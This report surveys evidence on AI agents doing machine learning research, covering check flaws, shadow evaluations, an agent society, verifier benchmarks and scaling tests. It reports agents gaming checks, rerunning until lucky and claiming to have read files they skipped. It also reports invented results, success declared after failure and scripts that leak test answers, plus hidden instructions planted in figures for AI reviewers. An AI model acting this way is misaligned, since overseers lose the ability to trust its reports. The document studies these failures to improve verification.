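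Ordinary bugs arise independently of the check that might catch them, so a check that lets through 1% of them will keep letting through about 1%, however many kernels the system writes. But a search for high scores keeps whatever passes, so once it finds a flaw in the check, it can use that flaw every time and build later versions on it.

Let f be the check's false acceptance rate for ordinary mistakes, and h the share of wrong results that exploit a flaw in the check and always pass. The overall false acceptance rate is then

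h + (1 − h)f

With f at 1% and h at 10%, this comes to 10.9%. For an agent that is right on 80% of steps, the chance that 20 accepted steps in a chain are all correct falls from 95% to 58%. Making the check ten times stricter about ordinary mistakes raises that chance only to 61%, because the exploits still pass. The remedy is to find and fix the flaw, or to test the final result in a way the agent could not optimise for, as Chen and colleagues did.

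Lucky reruns combine both kinds of error. The variation between runs is random, but the agent decides how many times to try. If a useless method has a 5% chance of passing in one run, the chance that it passes at least once in n runs is

1 − 0.95ⁿ

If each run has a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one of 20 runs does is 64%. A reviewer who knows there were 20 runs can bring that chance back to 5% by accepting only a score that luck would produce about once in 400 runs, but a reviewer who sees only the best run has no reason to be so strict.

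### What a record of every run would fix

A complete record would list each run's settings, random seed, training time and score, including runs the agent abandoned. Suppose an agent reports 71.5% for its new method, compared with 70% for the old one. If the record shows ten nearly identical runs of the new method with an average of 70%, the new method is no better on average. In InnovationEval, such a record would have revealed the reruns and the slower training of Sol's method. Owen and Bye had to check every result themselves because they could not trust the write-ups, and they argue that this makes AI less useful for research.

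The software that launches the training runs should produce this record, because agents often leave out what they failed to do. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*, asked 12 agents to review collections of code or documents. In two-thirds of runs, the agent did not open some of the files. In about four out of five of those runs, it did not tell the user, and it often claimed to have read everything. In runs with such false reports, agents missed planted defects almost twice as often as in runs where they opened every file. Automatic monitoring can also catch at least some reruns, as it did in the second alignment experiment.

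Even an accurate record of every run wouldn't reveal other errors. Sakana's system could have logged every kernel faithfully and still reported false speeds, because the measurements were wrong. Contaminated training data would look like any other data unless someone compared it with the test questions. A list of runs also wouldn't show that an agent had borrowed its method from earlier work.

But a record of failed runs would let researchers recover good ideas that agents had wrongly rejected. Fable 5.1 dropped SDPO after several negative experiments, and Epoch could recognise this as a mistake only because it already knew that the method worked. When nobody knows the answer in advance, another researcher could at least use the record to look for a bug in the code or an obviously poor setting before spending $70 on another run.

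## Open-ended projects graded by experts: sound engineering, weak conclusions

Epoch AI could give its agents a score to beat, but many research questions have no such target, so someone has to judge whether the answer is good. Conferences rely on peer review, in which other researchers read a paper and recommend accepting or rejecting it, but their judgments are inconsistent. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, twice had two committees review the same papers, and they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and report only the ones that are accepted.

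Peter Kirgis, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues raise both problems in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026) and propose an alternative, the shadow evaluation. They give an agent the main question of a good paper that is not yet public, and that paper's authors grade the agent's work as they would a conference submission. The agent can't find the answer online or remember it from training, and the graders have already spent months on the same question.

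### Two questions and six days

The researchers used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One, from a team at the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, is about whether a language model's personality can be described as a position in a space of traits, and changed by editing the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. The usual alternative, activation steering, changes the model's internal signals while it runs and leaves the weights as they are.

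The other paper, from a team that includes Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto, is about TabPFN, a model that fills in a missing column of a table. TabPFN reads complete rows as examples and predicts the missing values in the others without further training. If the new rows differ too much from the examples, its predictions get worse without warning. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off when accuracy drops, but not when the data change harmlessly. The agent could look inside the model but not at the correct answers, and its method had to rely on a property specific to models like TabPFN.

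Both agents used Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, an open-source program that gives a model tools and keeps it working. Each had a Linux computer, access to the open web, $3,000 to spend on calls to the model, and credit for renting chips. The researchers gave them five days, then added a sixth when both handed in drafts that their own AI reviewer rated "Weak Reject".

The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. When four rented machines kept crashing in the TabPFN project, the agent traced the fault to a missing system directory and fixed it. People stepped in only to patch a bug in OpenClaw, extend the deadline and ask for a more readable rewrite. Helper agents invented or misreported results five times, and the main agent caught every case, as its instructions required.

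The original authors rejected both papers:

| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 (Reject) | 1 out of 6 (Strong Reject) |
| Reviewer's confidence | 4 out of 5 | 5 out of 5 |

David Africa, who reviewed the personas paper, could see no principle behind the agent's choices. The agent had studied five traits, such as cheerful and formal, but the results did not hold up when it tested ten. It measured each trait mainly by counting words from an associated list. But it had trained the model on text typical of the trait, so a high count might show only that the model had picked up some vocabulary. The paper also acknowledged that editing weights worked no better than activation steering in a fair comparison.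 Africa did find one result significant, that a model could adopt the style of a misaligned model without its harmful behaviour.

The TabPFN paper claimed that no signal inside the model helps to detect harmful changes in the data. Nguyen called this "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts. The paper recommended a simpler alarm instead, which Nguyen considered a copy of earlier work. The alarm scored 0.76 on artificial changes to the data and 0.60 on real changes, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

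Africa and Nguyen knew that an AI had written the papers, and each had already answered the question in another way. Africa said in a side comment that the agent's paper missed the point of the original. Some of the core team, including Kapoor, are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively. These are sources of bias, but they can't explain faults such as a circular measurement or a claim that goes far beyond its evidence. The agents' own reviewers found most of the same faults.

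### The agents had already heard the criticism

Each agent could send its draft to an AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper and a NeurIPS review form. Kirgis and colleagues compared the last of these reviews with the experts' main criticisms:

| Paper | Expert's criticism | Agent's final self-review |
|---|---|---|
| Personas | Editing weights has no shown advantage over steering | Makes no clear claim of control, only of measurement |
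| Personas | Dense, heavily hedged writing | Contains a 40-line block of hedging against imagined reviewers |
| Personas | Hand-picked traits | Hand-picked traits that make the easiest possible case |
| Personas | Possibly circular measure | Unclear how a fixed word list can measure verbosity |
| Personas | Small training data with little justification | Result on harmful behaviour is almost true by definition |
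| TabPFN | General claim from a few experiments | Six failed statistics do not rule out an advantage |
| TabPFN | No original positive contribution | Off-the-shelf method that mostly confirms what was known |
| TabPFN | Unclear paper and weak validation | Compares against its own versions of rival methods, not the released code |

Some pairs match only loosely, such as the two comments on training data. But the self-review clearly identified the most damaging flaws in each paper.

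The agents did not act properly on the self-review's objections. The self-review never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds, and the agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. They gave serious objections similar weight to the minor ones listed alongside them in long lists. They also relied too much on an outside tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which had recommended accepting early drafts.

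Fei and colleagues had found the same thing in most of their runs. Better error detection would not have helped much, because the agents already had the criticism but had no good response to it.

The AI reviewers deserve only limited credit for rejecting both papers. Their rating of "Weak Reject" was too lenient for either paper, and a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well on this sample. Kirgis and colleagues would need to include some good papers to test whether the reviewers can recognise them.

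### What researchers had predicted

Before sharing any results, the core team surveyed twelve collaborators, who knew how the agents would work but not what the questions were. The median forecast was a 30% chance that the original authors would at least weakly accept a paper, with answers ranging from 10% or less to 95%. Two rejections hardly test this forecast, since a 30% chance per paper would produce two rejections about half the time.

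Seven of the twelve expected that any failure would come mainly from a lack of creativity or judgement, and the core team interprets the result the same way. Ten expected the agents to take shortcuts that a skilled researcher would avoid, and the agents did. Most also expected obvious formatting errors. Both papers ran over the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without a review.

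The respondents were too pessimistic about engineering. Nine of eleven expected an agent to get stuck in a loop of errors it could not fix, but neither agent did. Seven expected selective reporting, yet the researchers found no significant reward hacking when they read the logs. The agents started with attractive claims and dropped them when the evidence contradicted them. Some collaborators thought settling so early on a negative result was a kind of reward hacking.

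### How six failures became "no signal works"

The TabPFN agent's main claim went wrong in stages:

1. The agent proposed six ways to detect harmful changes from the model's internals. The original authors found its early ideas reasonable and similar to their own.
2. It tested them, mostly on data it had altered artificially. All six had failed within 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left.
3. It concluded that no such detector could exist and began a paper about this negative result.
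4. A repeat of the experiments on a second model seemed to contradict the conclusion. The agent checked the statistics and found a mistake.
5. The AI reviewer rejected ten drafts in a row. The final self-review objected that six failures did not prove the general claim.
6. The agent submitted the paper with the claim still in it, along with a thorough list of limitations.

The measurements at the second step were probably right. Nguyen knew from experience that these signals do not work, so repeating the runs with new random seeds would not have helped. The agent went wrong at the third step, when it generalised from six signals to all possible ones.

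The inference was weak. If one in ten of the signals a researcher might try would work, six chosen at random would all fail 53% of the time. If the experiments were too small and detected a working signal only half the time, all six would appear to fail 74% of the time. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one working signal, the agent would need to test 29 signals with perfect experiments, or 59 with the weak ones.

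The error would have been easiest to stop before the agent started writing, by comparing the claim, which covered every possible signal, with the experiments, which covered six. The agent's reviewer eventually made this comparison and objected, but the agent didn't have to resolve the objection. A rule that blocked further drafts until it did would have forced the agent to test more signals or claim less.

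The agent could have run another easy check at the second step by adding a signal that was certain to work, such as one calculated from the correct answers, and seeing whether its experiments detected it. If they missed even that signal, the six failures would mean very little.

These checks could have prevented a bad conclusion, but they would not have produced a good paper. The finding that these six signals do not help is sound, but it does not answer the question. The agent needed a new idea to do that, and it never changed its approach after the first 14 hours. The researchers may have contributed to the problem by requiring a paper and giving the agent no way to report that it had failed.

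The personas agent also stopped looking too soon. It planned to spend 36 to 48 hours comparing three methods, but settled on the first after five hours because the early results looked encouraging. Both agents still had more than half of their $3,000 when they finished.

The weaker agents in the nanoGPT speedrun had also given up too early, and *Agon* (2026), a paper about a large automated research system, describes the same habit. In an example from *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a guide to research with AI, an agent's experiment ran out of memory, and the agent concluded that the method "doesn't scale". It later found that the code was building a huge, unnecessary matrix. Once that was fixed, the method clearly beat the baseline. The guide therefore tells agents to treat every crash as a bug and not as evidence against the idea. This rule would have been less help with the TabPFN agent's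 mistake, because that agent's experiments had run properly.

### Does the pattern hold in larger samples?

Two papers are too few to show how common these failures are. For *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 117 papers written by AI agents. They built ResearchArena, a simple framework in which an agent chooses an idea within a field, runs the experiments and writes the paper. Three agents each made three attempts in each of 13 areas of computer science, and each paper cost about $9.

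AI reviewers scored each paper on a scale from 0 to 10, first from the manuscript alone and then with access to the code and logs. The researchers also inspected every paper themselves:

| | Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | Codex (GPT-5.4) | Kimi Code (K2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper does not match the code or results | 31% | 5% | 77% |
| False or faulty references | 36% | 8% | 72% |
| Too little evidence | 26% | 41% | 82% |
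| Planned work missing | 18% | 21% | 33% |
| Average score, manuscript only | 5.45 | 4.93 | 4.24 |
| Average score, with code and logs | 4.60 | 4.51 | 3.38 |

None of the 117 papers met the standard of a top conference, and every agent was weakest on experimental rigour. Codex was the most honest, partly because it attempted less. It planned about six experiments per project, compared with 13 for Kimi Code, and often called its work a pilot study. Running Codex again on faster chips did not improve its papers, so computing power was probably not the main limit.

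The manuscript alone was a poor guide to quality. Claude Code's average score of 5.45 fell between the averages for human papers that a leading conference had rejected (5.34) and accepted (5.59). Zhang and colleagues also sorted the manuscript reviews into acceptances and rejections, and 41% of Claude Code's papers were accepted, which is a false acceptance rate if none of them was good enough.

*NeuriCo*, which describes an open-source research system, gives a more favourable account of the agents' honesty. In 180 runs on more than 60 machine learning ideas, the agents reported null results honestly. They were also good at summarising literature and preparing data, but they could not judge the quality of research. This closely matches the shadow evaluations, where the agents ran their experiments well but drew poor conclusions from them.

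Honesty may depend heavily on the agent and the task. *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, October 2026) reported on nine frontier agents that wrote follow-ups to scientific papers, mostly in physics, chemistry and related fields. Scientists at US national laboratories supplied unpublished research directions and listed the conditions a good paper must meet. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, usually because they described work the agent had not done or gave numbers that contradicted its records. The honest agents in the shadow evaluations were therefore not typical of all agents, even in 2026.

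### Success declared after failure

In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) traced some false reports to their source. They used six specialised agents, plus a separate coding agent that ran the experiments, to attempt four machine learning projects. Three failed, and the fourth produced a paper that passed review at Agents4Science, an experimental conference for research by AI.

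The agents repeatedly reported success when an experiment had clearly failed. One reason was that the evaluating agent read the summary written during the experiment instead of the raw logs, so an optimistic phrase in the summary could become the evidence for the next stage. Trehan and Chopra recommend using software, or an agent that sees only the raw data, to evaluate the results.

Other mistakes began in the design. In one case, the system tested a hypothesis even though its baseline, the existing method it was meant to improve on, performed 95% below the published benchmark, which made the comparison meaningless. Looking up the published number would have exposed the problem before the main experiment.

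In another project, training was slow and hit time limits. The coding agent treated this as a fault and replaced the planned method with a simpler, more familiar one. The new code could run without errors and still not test the original idea, so a reviewer has to compare the code with the plan to catch such a substitution.

These four attempts used models from 2025, and each ran only once or twice. They explain how such errors arise but not how often.

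### The AI Scientist's 42% failure rate

An older figure suggests that agents fail mainly at coding. *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (February 2025) found that the AI Scientist could not carry out five of its twelve ideas (42%) because of coding errors. With so few ideas, the true rate could plausibly lie between 15% and 72%.

The 42% figure applies to the first version of the system, which Sakana AI released in 2024, and not to AI Scientist-v2 or the agents in the shadow evaluations. The first version used a coding assistant called Aider to modify template experiments that people had written. AI Scientist-v2, from 2025, dropped the templates and explored many variants of an experiment. One of its three submissions scored above the acceptance threshold at a conference workshop.

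*CodeScientist* (2025), published a month after the test of the AI Scientist, reported that another system could not implement an even higher share of its planned experiments, 59%. The two shadow evaluations suggest that this problem has shrunk considerably.

The more lasting lesson from the AI Scientist is that an experiment can run without crashing and still produce worthless results. One experiment was supposed to compare four values of a setting called e, from 2 to 5, but a bug kept e at 2 every time. If the program had recorded the value of e for each run, the mistake would have been obvious.

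### Better supervision and newer models

One objection is that nobody would use agents without guidance in practice. Africa and Nguyen deliberately gave no hints, whereas a real supervisor might have looked at the TabPFN project on the first day and told the agent to keep searching. Supervision plausibly helps, but the evidence is limited. *CodeScientist* used human input at five steps, and an early pilot without it produced more duplicate ideas and less convincing results, though the sample was small. In *Agon*, a person had to tell the agent several times to search systematically before it left its familiar approach.

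Supervision would limit the damage from an agent's mistakes, but it would take time from people who know the subject well enough to spot them. The shadow evaluations test whether a researcher can hand a whole project to an agent, and they provide much weaker evidence of how useful agents are as assistants.

Cong Lu, who helped create the AI Scientist, argued that the agents needed tighter control from the surrounding software and that this would easily solve some of the problems, according to Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese translation of a *Nature* news story. Tighter control would probably fix exceeded page limits and unused budgets, but it is less clear that it would fix weak conclusions. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's agent software, and sent the agent back to work with a new review whenever it stopped early. The agent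 improved by finding a dataset with real changes, but it still ran experiments that were too small and contributed nothing new. It also spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying hypotheses, and had little left for testing the best one.

Newer models may do better. Opus 4.8 wrote much better papers when it reasoned at length than when it did not reason. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test Opus 5 and Fable 5, but they say Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research. Those limits may also have hurt its performance in Owen and Bye's InnovationEval test.

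Recent progress looks uneven, as it did in METR's November tests. In the same month, Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, reported that the newest models produced better study designs than those in a leading political scientist's published work, but mostly failed to choose better questions. If this result carries over from political science to AI research, agents may stop running experiments as small as the TabPFN agent's before they learn what to try when the first six ideas fail.

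How much this weakness slows AI companies depends on how much of their progress requires open-ended research. In their essay *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan expect agents to keep making rapid gains where success is easy to measure, such as in the efficiency of existing systems. They doubt that such gains alone would lead to explosive progress, but acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether open-ended research is necessary for it.

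## AI agents checking each other's research

The agents in the shadow evaluations needed supervision from experts in the subject, who have little time to spare. If AI could check the work instead, companies could make much more use of unreliable agents, because a check that catches 99% of wrong steps keeps even a long chain of work mostly sound.

In the largest trial of this idea, 936 AI agents run by 35 laboratories did research and checked one another's results for twelve weeks in 2026. Rehaan Ahmad, Samuel Schmidgall and colleagues reported the outcome in November in a preprint, *A Society of AI Scientists*, and Maier (2026) describes it in detail in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*. People supplied the hardware, budgets and research topics but were supposed to leave the coding, debugging and editing to the agents. About two-thirds of the agents ran on Claude models.

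The agents posted 936 studies, with code and data, to a shared server. They also exchanged about 9,500 messages in 229 chat rooms they set up. A ledger linked 1.92 million reported numbers, about 2,000 per study, to the output files they came from. If a paper reported 84% accuracy, another agent could open the file and recalculate the figure. Most experiments used language models with 14 billion parameters or fewer, so other agents could check the results by running code.

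Agents did run such audits and reproduced every claim they tested, possibly in part because of the ledger. In Welleck's study, by contrast, papers often contradicted the agents' own records, and only three of the nine agents produced a paper that passed the integrity check, according to EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers*.

Agents also corrected themselves. Of the 62 agents in the first laboratory, 20 openly withdrew or revised a claim before their papers came out. They made 32 such corrections, often within hours of making the claim. This doesn't show how many errors remained, since the other 42 agents may have had nothing to correct or may not have looked. Incentives probably helped, since negative results came to earn the same credit as positive ones. Only 22.6% of all studies reported support for their main hypothesis. These agents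 had less reason to disguise a failure than the InnovationEval agents, which had to beat a strong existing method.

An audit that compares a paper with an output file shows only whether the agent reported the number correctly. If the experiment was faulty, the file contains the faulty result, and a paper that reports it accurately passes the audit.

### Reading the paper or reading the code

In the final week, one laboratory founded the Journal of Agent Research, with an agent as editor and other agents as referees. It handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65, or less than four cents each.

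Referees that saw only the text were poor at separating good papers from bad ones. They caught the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts, but they raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions. Of the 11 drafts that did not draw the objection, five (45%) were flawed, compared with half of all 32 drafts, so passing the review was hardly any evidence of quality.

The referees objected to the corrected versions because those versions disclosed the limitation. The editor concluded that text-only referees "cannot tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one". An agent that hid a weakness would have fared almost as well as one that admitted it.

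Reading the code worked much better. When the referees stopped because their credits had run out, the editor looked at the code behind three waiting submissions. Within 15 minutes it found a serious problem in each:

- One program was supposed to verify answers but looked them up in the answer key.
- One prompt gave the model the functions it was supposed to discover.
- One script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer.

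An audit of the saved numbers would have missed all three. Less than two minutes after the editor posted a warning, another agent checked its own submission, found that benchmark answers had leaked into it, and withdrew it. Without the leak, the reported accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant. These cases show that reviewers that read code can find silent errors quickly, but they are too few to give an error rate for such reviewers.

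A larger test shows what text-only reviews are still good for. A guest editor turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the studies' own data. Maier reports these results:

| Referee's rating of the criticism | Criticisms tested | Overturned the paper's main conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Major | 156 | 77 (49%) |
| Minor | 120 | 24 (20%) |

An editor who believed every major criticism would have been wrong about half the time, and one who ignored the minor ones would have missed 24 of the 101 criticisms that mattered. Running the scripts settled each case. Cheap reviewers can therefore be useful for raising suspicions, as long as something more reliable tests them, so that a false alarm leads to running one short script rather than losing a good paper.

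### Sound numbers, few new ideas

The agents were much worse at interpreting results than at checking numbers. Of 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, 68% presented this as proof that there was no effect. The TabPFN agent made much the same mistake when it concluded from six failures that no signal works. In another case, agents plotted thousands of rate-limit errors, which occur when a program sends requests to a service too quickly, and described the result as a "collapse" of self-improvement. Rerunning their plotting code would have reproduced the plot without revealing the mistake.

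They also introduced few new ideas. Their most popular topic was continual learning, which means teaching a model new things without making it forget old ones. Ahmad, Schmidgall and colleagues compared the agents' main studies on it with human papers from major conferences:

| | Agents (125 studies) | People (166 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, metric or problem setting | 20% | 90% |
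| Proposed a fix that beat the strongest existing method | 11% | 76% |

The comparison puts the agents at a disadvantage, because conferences select papers partly for novelty and nobody had filtered the agents' studies this way. But most of the agents' studies only diagnosed a problem in a test setup the agents had built themselves, without attempting a solution.

In a second comparison, two Gemini models rated 202 agent papers and 202 similar human preprints without being told who had written them. The human papers scored only 0.39 points higher for novelty on a ten-point scale, and the agents' papers scored about two points higher for experimental rigour. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) accordingly reported that agents had done more rigorous research than people. The agents' overall advantage came entirely from the first laboratory,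 which had a structured process for replicating results. Papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human ones.

The ratings themselves deserve little weight because the Gemini models received only the text. In the same study, all 21 text-only AI judges failed a sanity check that used text with its words scrambled.

More checking would not have produced the missing ideas, and some kinds of sharing narrowed the search. In controlled trials, agents that could see one another's scores clustered around an early leader and explored less.

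### CRED: from 30% to 99% of planted errors

The agent society shows that AI reviewers can find errors, but it doesn't show what share of errors they find. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) measured that share in *Verifying the Verifiers*, using a benchmark called CRED. Their project at the University of Zurich had used AI to generate 1,000 economics papers between January and April 2026, each estimating the effect of a policy such as a tax or a law. Checking all the papers by hand would have cost too much. They listed possible errors, planted errors in papers, and counted how many of the planted errors each AI verifier found.

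Recall is the share of real errors that a verifier finds, and precision is the share of its reported errors that are real. Suppose 20 of 100 papers contain an error, and a verifier flags 24 papers, 18 of which contain one. Its recall is 18/20, or 90%, and its precision is 18/24, or 75%. It misses two of the 20 flawed papers, a false acceptance rate of 10%, and raises six false alarms.

Precision also depends on how common errors are. If only two of the 100 papers contained an error, the same verifier would find 1.8 of them on average and raise about seven false alarms. Its precision would fall to about 20%, even though its detection and false-alarm rates would be unchanged.

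Recall on CRED rose quickly:

| Date | Best recall | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, first reasoning models | About 30% | More than two in three |
| February 2026 | About 83% | One in six |
| July 2026, Codex 5.6 Sol | 99% | One in 100 |

The lowest price of finding half the errors also fell about 90-fold in a year. Combinations of models, mostly ones with freely available weights, gave especially good value.

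The 99% figure applies to papers with one planted error. Recall fell when a paper contained several, as bad papers often do. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott measured precision only on an earlier model, Codex 5.5, so the record recall has no matching precision figure. Precision matters because a verifier could find every error by objecting to everything. The verifiers' confidence scores were also unreliable, so a research team could not use them to decide which papers a person needed to read.

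### Why machine learning errors may be harder to find

If AI verifiers also caught 99% of errors in machine learning research, they would be accurate enough for fairly long projects. If they caught only 80% of real errors, the chance that the earlier chain of 20 steps is sound would fall from 95% to about 38%.

Recall is likely to be lower for natural errors than for planted ones. An error planted in a finished paper may contradict the rest of it, but a natural error usually happens before the agent starts writing, so the whole paper is consistent with it. For example, if the sparse-attention code lets a model see the word it should predict, the loss will be misleadingly low, and the graphs and conclusion will match it.

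Natural errors have also escaped the author's own checks. A verifier built on a similar model may miss them too, since models share many of their errors. Planted errors are more representative of the errors that could occur, but a reviewer mostly needs to find the ones the author overlooked.

Economics papers of this kind also tend to use a few standard methods, so it is practical to catalogue the errors. A new way of training a model can fail in ways nobody has listed, and the evidence is often in the code or the training data rather than the paper.

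Machine learning does have the advantage that its experiments can be rerun, unlike a country's tax reform. A verifier can repeat an experiment with new random seeds or remove a suspicious component, as the agent with the leaked answers did.

### The verification gap

A verifier can use this advantage only if it has the code and a record of the runs. The August 2026 survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues) examined what 24 automated research systems make public. Twenty (83%) had public code, but only nine (38%) had public random seeds or execution traces (logs of what a program did). With the code alone, an outsider can see how a result might have been produced, but not whether any run produced it.

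Only nine systems reported any method for checking that their ideas were new. This figure is less certain than the figures for code and traces. When a second person classified ten of the systems from their abstracts, the results matched the original classification 90% of the time for what each system had released, but only 60% of the time for novelty checks. Ding and colleagues also did not test whether the released code ran. The agent society published its code, data, reviews and chat logs, which shows that fuller disclosure is practical.

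The survey illustrates the gap with an agent that claimed success on all eight of its tasks, none of which passed verification. The example comes from *Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)* (Chen, 2025). Chen gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, small tasks that took two to eight minutes, and ran each once. A claim counted as verified only if a logging system contained a finished run with the right files, but this version of the test did not require the agent to log anything. The agent could therefore have done a task properly and still failed verification, so the result is stronger evidence of missing records than of undone work.

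Chen then made logging compulsory and had a program look for the evidence after each run. Two of the eight tasks failed this check. Chen counts them as false claims, although the program blocked both. Chen next added a check before each run to reject plans with missing or placeholder details, which resulted in seven verified tasks and one rejected plan. Together, the checks added only about 8% to the running time. They help guard against invented results, but they mostly confirm that a run finished and left the expected files, so a run with leaked answers could easily pass.

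### Reviewers that prefer AI writing

Developers often use another model to judge whether a paper is good when no program can decide. Ding and colleagues cite several audits in which AI reviewers overrated AI-written papers, marked down statements that disclosed risks, and rewarded confident overclaiming. This seems to be partly because AI judges give higher scores to text they can easily predict, which tends to include their own writing.

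The penalty for disclosing risks is consistent with what happened at the Journal of Agent Research. If a company trained its research agents on such reviews, it would teach them to hide weaknesses in their work.

This bias makes some impressive results hard to interpret. In September 2026, Google presented ScientistTwo, a system whose papers scored higher than human papers accepted at three leading machine learning conferences. But the reviewer was also an AI model, as Torres (2026) points out in *No. 027*.

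People can also manipulate AI reviewers. *No. 036* (Torres, 2026) describes published figures that contained hidden instructions for AI reviewers. The same newsletter covers MoltJournal, a server where agents review one another's papers. The reviewers come from different model families where possible, which should reduce shared errors but not eliminate them.

Ratings of ideas have a similar weakness. In one experiment the survey describes, expert reviewers rated an AI system's ideas as more novel than those of human researchers. When researchers later carried out both sets of ideas, the ones that had seemed highly novel did not hold up.

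### What rerunning the code can catch

Rerunning code answers a narrow question: does this program produce this number? Many errors leave the answer unchanged, so they need another kind of check:

| Error | Does rerunning the same code expose it? | What else could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented or miscopied number | Yes | Comparing the paper with the saved output |
| Lucky random seed | Only with new seeds | A record of every run |
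| Silent bug | Usually not | Reading the code, or a test with a known answer |
| Leaked test answers | No | Comparing the training data with the test questions |
| Easier task in place of the planned one | No | A target set before the run |
| Biased measurement | No | Data from outside the experiment |
| Conclusion broader than the evidence | No | Comparing the claim with what the experiments covered |
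| Unoriginal idea | No | A search of earlier work |

AI reviewers can already help with several of the errors that a rerun misses. The journal's editor found leaked answers and faulty scripts by reading code, which takes minutes. A person can set a target in advance just as quickly by writing down the dataset, the measure and the score that would count as success. An agent that switches to an easier task will then fail the check, even if its code runs well.

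Biased measurements are harder to deal with. Ding and colleagues give the example of social scientists who use language models in place of human participants. Some of these simulations got the direction of effects right but consistently exaggerated their size. Rerunning them would repeat the error, and only data from real people would reveal it.

A failed check also does not show where the mistake is. In tests from 2025 that the survey cites, even leading models identified the step where a group of agents went wrong only about 14% of the time. Newer models may do better, but the savings from frequent checks depend on redoing only the bad step. A team that cannot find that step may have to repeat the whole project.

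## Large training runs: errors that surface late and cost much

A team that cannot find the faulty step in a small project can start again for a few hundred dollars, but restarting a full-scale training run is rarely an option. Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3, its 2024 language model, on up to 16,000 chips at once, and such runs can last for months. Developers try to catch errors before a run begins, and they save the model often enough that a later fault destroys little work.

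### Forecasting a large model from small ones

Before the main run, Meta trained a ladder of models with 40 million to 16 billion parameters, as it explains in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). It gave them compute budgets from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²² arithmetic operations. For each budget it looked for the model size with the lowest loss, and then fitted a curve to the winners:

D = A × C^α

Here C is the compute budget, D is the best number of tokens (words or pieces of words) to train on, and A and α are fitted numbers. Meta found α to be about 0.53. It then extended the curve to its full budget of 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, 3,800 times the compute used in the largest test. This gave a recommended size of 402 billion parameters, trained on 16.55 trillion tokens, and Meta built a model with 405 billion.

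Small errors in such a curve do little harm. Over a 3,800-fold extrapolation, an error of 0.01 in the exponent α changes the recommended number of tokens by about 9%, while an error of 0.2 changes it fivefold. Meta also found that the loss depended less on the exact model size as compute budgets grew, which left more room for mistakes. A related forecast of a benchmark score was only slightly too low.

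The effect of an individual improvement can be harder to extrapolate from small models to large ones. When Meta added practice problems from two math benchmarks at the end of training, its 8-billion-parameter model improved by 24.0% on one benchmark and 6.4% on the other, but its 405-billion-parameter model hardly improved. Meta attributes this to the large model already being able to reason well without them. Researchers who had tested only the small model would have expected a large gain.

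OpenAI began testing about a year before the main training run for GPT-4.5, which it released in February 2025. *Behind GPT-4.5* (Hamamoto, 2026), an AI-assisted article based on a video discussion by the team, describes how OpenAI started from the known configuration of GPT-4, added new elements one at a time, and checked at each stage whether the benefit persisted as the model grew. Microsoft AI (2026) likewise developed MAI-Thinking-1 through repeated changes to architecture and data, guided by experiments.

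### How much testing is worth buying?

Suppose a change has passed every small test but still has a 5% chance of spoiling a $100 million run. Its expected cost is

0.05 × $100 million = $5 million

If the change would save 2% of the compute, it is worth only $2 million, so the developer should leave it out or test it further.

A developer should pay at most pcL to test a change, where p is the chance that the change is bad, c is the share of bad changes the test catches, and L is the cost of a spoiled run. Suppose the expected loss without a test, pL, is $5 million. A trial at 2% of full scale that costs $2 million and catches 60% of bad changes is worth running, because it saves $3 million on average. A trial at 10% of full scale costs $10 million, and even if it catches 90% of bad changes, it saves only $4.5 million on average, which is less than it costs.

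The larger trial makes sense when it tests many changes at once. With ten independent changes, each with a 5% risk, the chance that at least one is bad is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. The expected loss is $40 million, and a trial that detects nine in ten bad combinations saves about $36 million. If a single change makes the trial fail, the team can find it by repeatedly testing half of the remaining candidates, which takes up to four more trials.

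Trials that combine changes matter more when agents produce many small improvements. If each of fifty changes has a 1% chance of being bad, there is a 39% chance that at least one is, even though each looks safe by itself.

The cost of a bad change also depends on when the team notices it. If the team notices a tenth of the way through and restarts, it loses $10 million instead of $100 million, and the expected cost of the original 5% risk falls to $500,000. Good monitoring during the run can therefore be worth more than an additional test beforehand.

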